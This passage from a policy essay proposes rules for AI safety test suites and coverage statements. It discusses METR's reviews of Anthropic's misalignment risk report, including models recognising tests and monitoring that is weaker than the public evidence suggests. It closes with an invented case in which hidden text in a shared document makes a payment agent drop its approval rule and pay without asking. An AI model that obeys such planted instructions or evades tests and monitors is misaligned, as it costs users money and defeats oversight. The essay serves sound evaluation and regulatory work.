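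### Moving targets and small firms

Developers may object that they can't prepare for a test that keeps changing. Fixed releases, with urgent tests in a supplement, would address much of this concern. A regulator could also judge a new model by the suite in force 60 days before its launch. The developer would still have to disclose and limit any serious failure discovered in those 60 days, because users face the same danger whether or not the suite included a test for it.

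Cost is a bigger problem for small firms. A five-person company that builds a booking agent on another company's model can't audit the whole range of AI risks, and the network hasn't settled which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. The rule could let such a firm rely on the model developer's coverage statement and test only what it has added, such as its tools, data and customers' languages. That would work only if the statement covered the model version and safeguards that the firm uses.

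Shared testing services would also help. PYMNTS reports that NIST's blind-testing programme is open to individuals as well as organisations, although it doesn't yet test safety. A firm too small to run even a first test could meet the deadline by switching off the affected feature. For a firm with a single product, that might mean closing for a month, so a regulator should probably allow smaller fixes, such as having a person approve each risky action.

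### Publishing gaps without helping attackers

Keeping a list of untested attacks secret leaves customers worse off, because they can't protect themselves from a gap they don't know about. Publishing the list could show criminals where to start, but attackers can also find weaknesses by trial and error, as the US Government Accountability Office's investigators did.

A sensible compromise is to publish the kind of gap but withhold the attack technique. If an entry reads "Not tested: hidden instructions in voice messages", customers know to be careful with voice messages, and attackers learn little that isn't obvious from the product. The developer could delay publishing the most serious gaps until an interim measure is in place, up to the 14-day limit. Outside reviewers should see the full list from the start and report whether anything withheld from the public changes their conclusions.

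### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

A developer can fill in every part of a coverage statement and still have too little evidence for its safety claims. Corporate Compliance Insights similarly warns of NIST's August draft that a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence. If reviewers only check that each part is there, they will be checking compliance with the list instead of judging the model.

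Two reviews by METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, show how to judge the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. It contains much of what a coverage statement should. Anthropic lists four limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that some misalignment may be harder to find than it expects. A separate section covers what the analysis leaves out.

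In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

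A safety case that depends on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker with every more capable model, even if no new attack or incident occurs. The developer therefore has to review the test suite when replacing the model.

The review also shows that withholding evidence can make readers of a public report too optimistic. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

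METR's independence was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and they report that their conclusions did not change during its check before publication. But even an unused veto can make reviewers more cautious, so the model rule should not allow one. A developer could still ask for the removal of dangerous details or trade secrets.

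For a second review, in November, METR had much wider access to non-public data. Anthropic could still redact this information, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether any findings depended on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but concludes that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. We can't attribute this disagreement to the wider access, because the two reviews covered different risks. But a reviewer asked only whether the models were safe enough might never have reported it. The model rule should therefore require reviewers to assess separately whether the risk is acceptable, whether the evidence supports that conclusion and whether any trigger has already occurred.

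A review should also state which version of the evidence it covers. METR (2026) did this in March for an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk. It reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March separately, described how the two reviews differed, and promised an update if changes in the final public version affected its opinion.

### One new attack under the rule

Suppose a company sells an office agent that can make payments but must ask its user before each one. The company's suite tests hidden instructions in documents and whether the agent keeps its rules after condensing its context, but never the two together. On 1 March 2027, researchers report an attack in which text hidden in a shared document causes the agent to lose the payment rule when it condenses its context. All the results below are invented.

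| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March | The report arrives and the 30-day clock starts. |
| 2 March | The owner tries the attack 20 times. The agent makes 6 payments without asking, and none in 20 control runs without the hidden text. The owner grades the failure as serious. |
| 5 March | The company changes its payment software to require the user's approval, whatever the agent remembers. It adds the gap to its coverage statement and suspends its claim that hidden instructions succeed less than 1% of the time. |
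| 31 March | The first test is due. The current model fails 15 of 60 cases and the previous model fails 14. |
| 30 April | The company has retrained the model. Outside reviewers run 60 new cases that the company has not seen, and the model passes them all. |
| 1 July | The new cases enter the main suite at its next scheduled release. |

The 20 attempts on 2 March are enough to justify an interim measure, but they give only a rough estimate of how often the attack works, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%. The 60 cases on 31 March narrow the interval to between 16% and 37%. They also show that the previous model fails about as often, so the weakness is not new.

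If the company misses the deadline on 31 March, the approval requirement stays and the claim remains suspended. The delay hurts the company more than its customers, who will find the product less convenient but won't lose money to the attack. This gives the company a reason to finish the test without a regulator having to fine it.

The clean result on 30 April is not enough to restore the old claim that hidden instructions succeed less than 1% of the time. With no failures in 60 independent cases, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. The company would need about 300 such cases without a failure to support the claim. Until then, it can claim a rate below 1% only for tasks short enough for the agent to keep its whole context, because those are the tasks its old tests covered.
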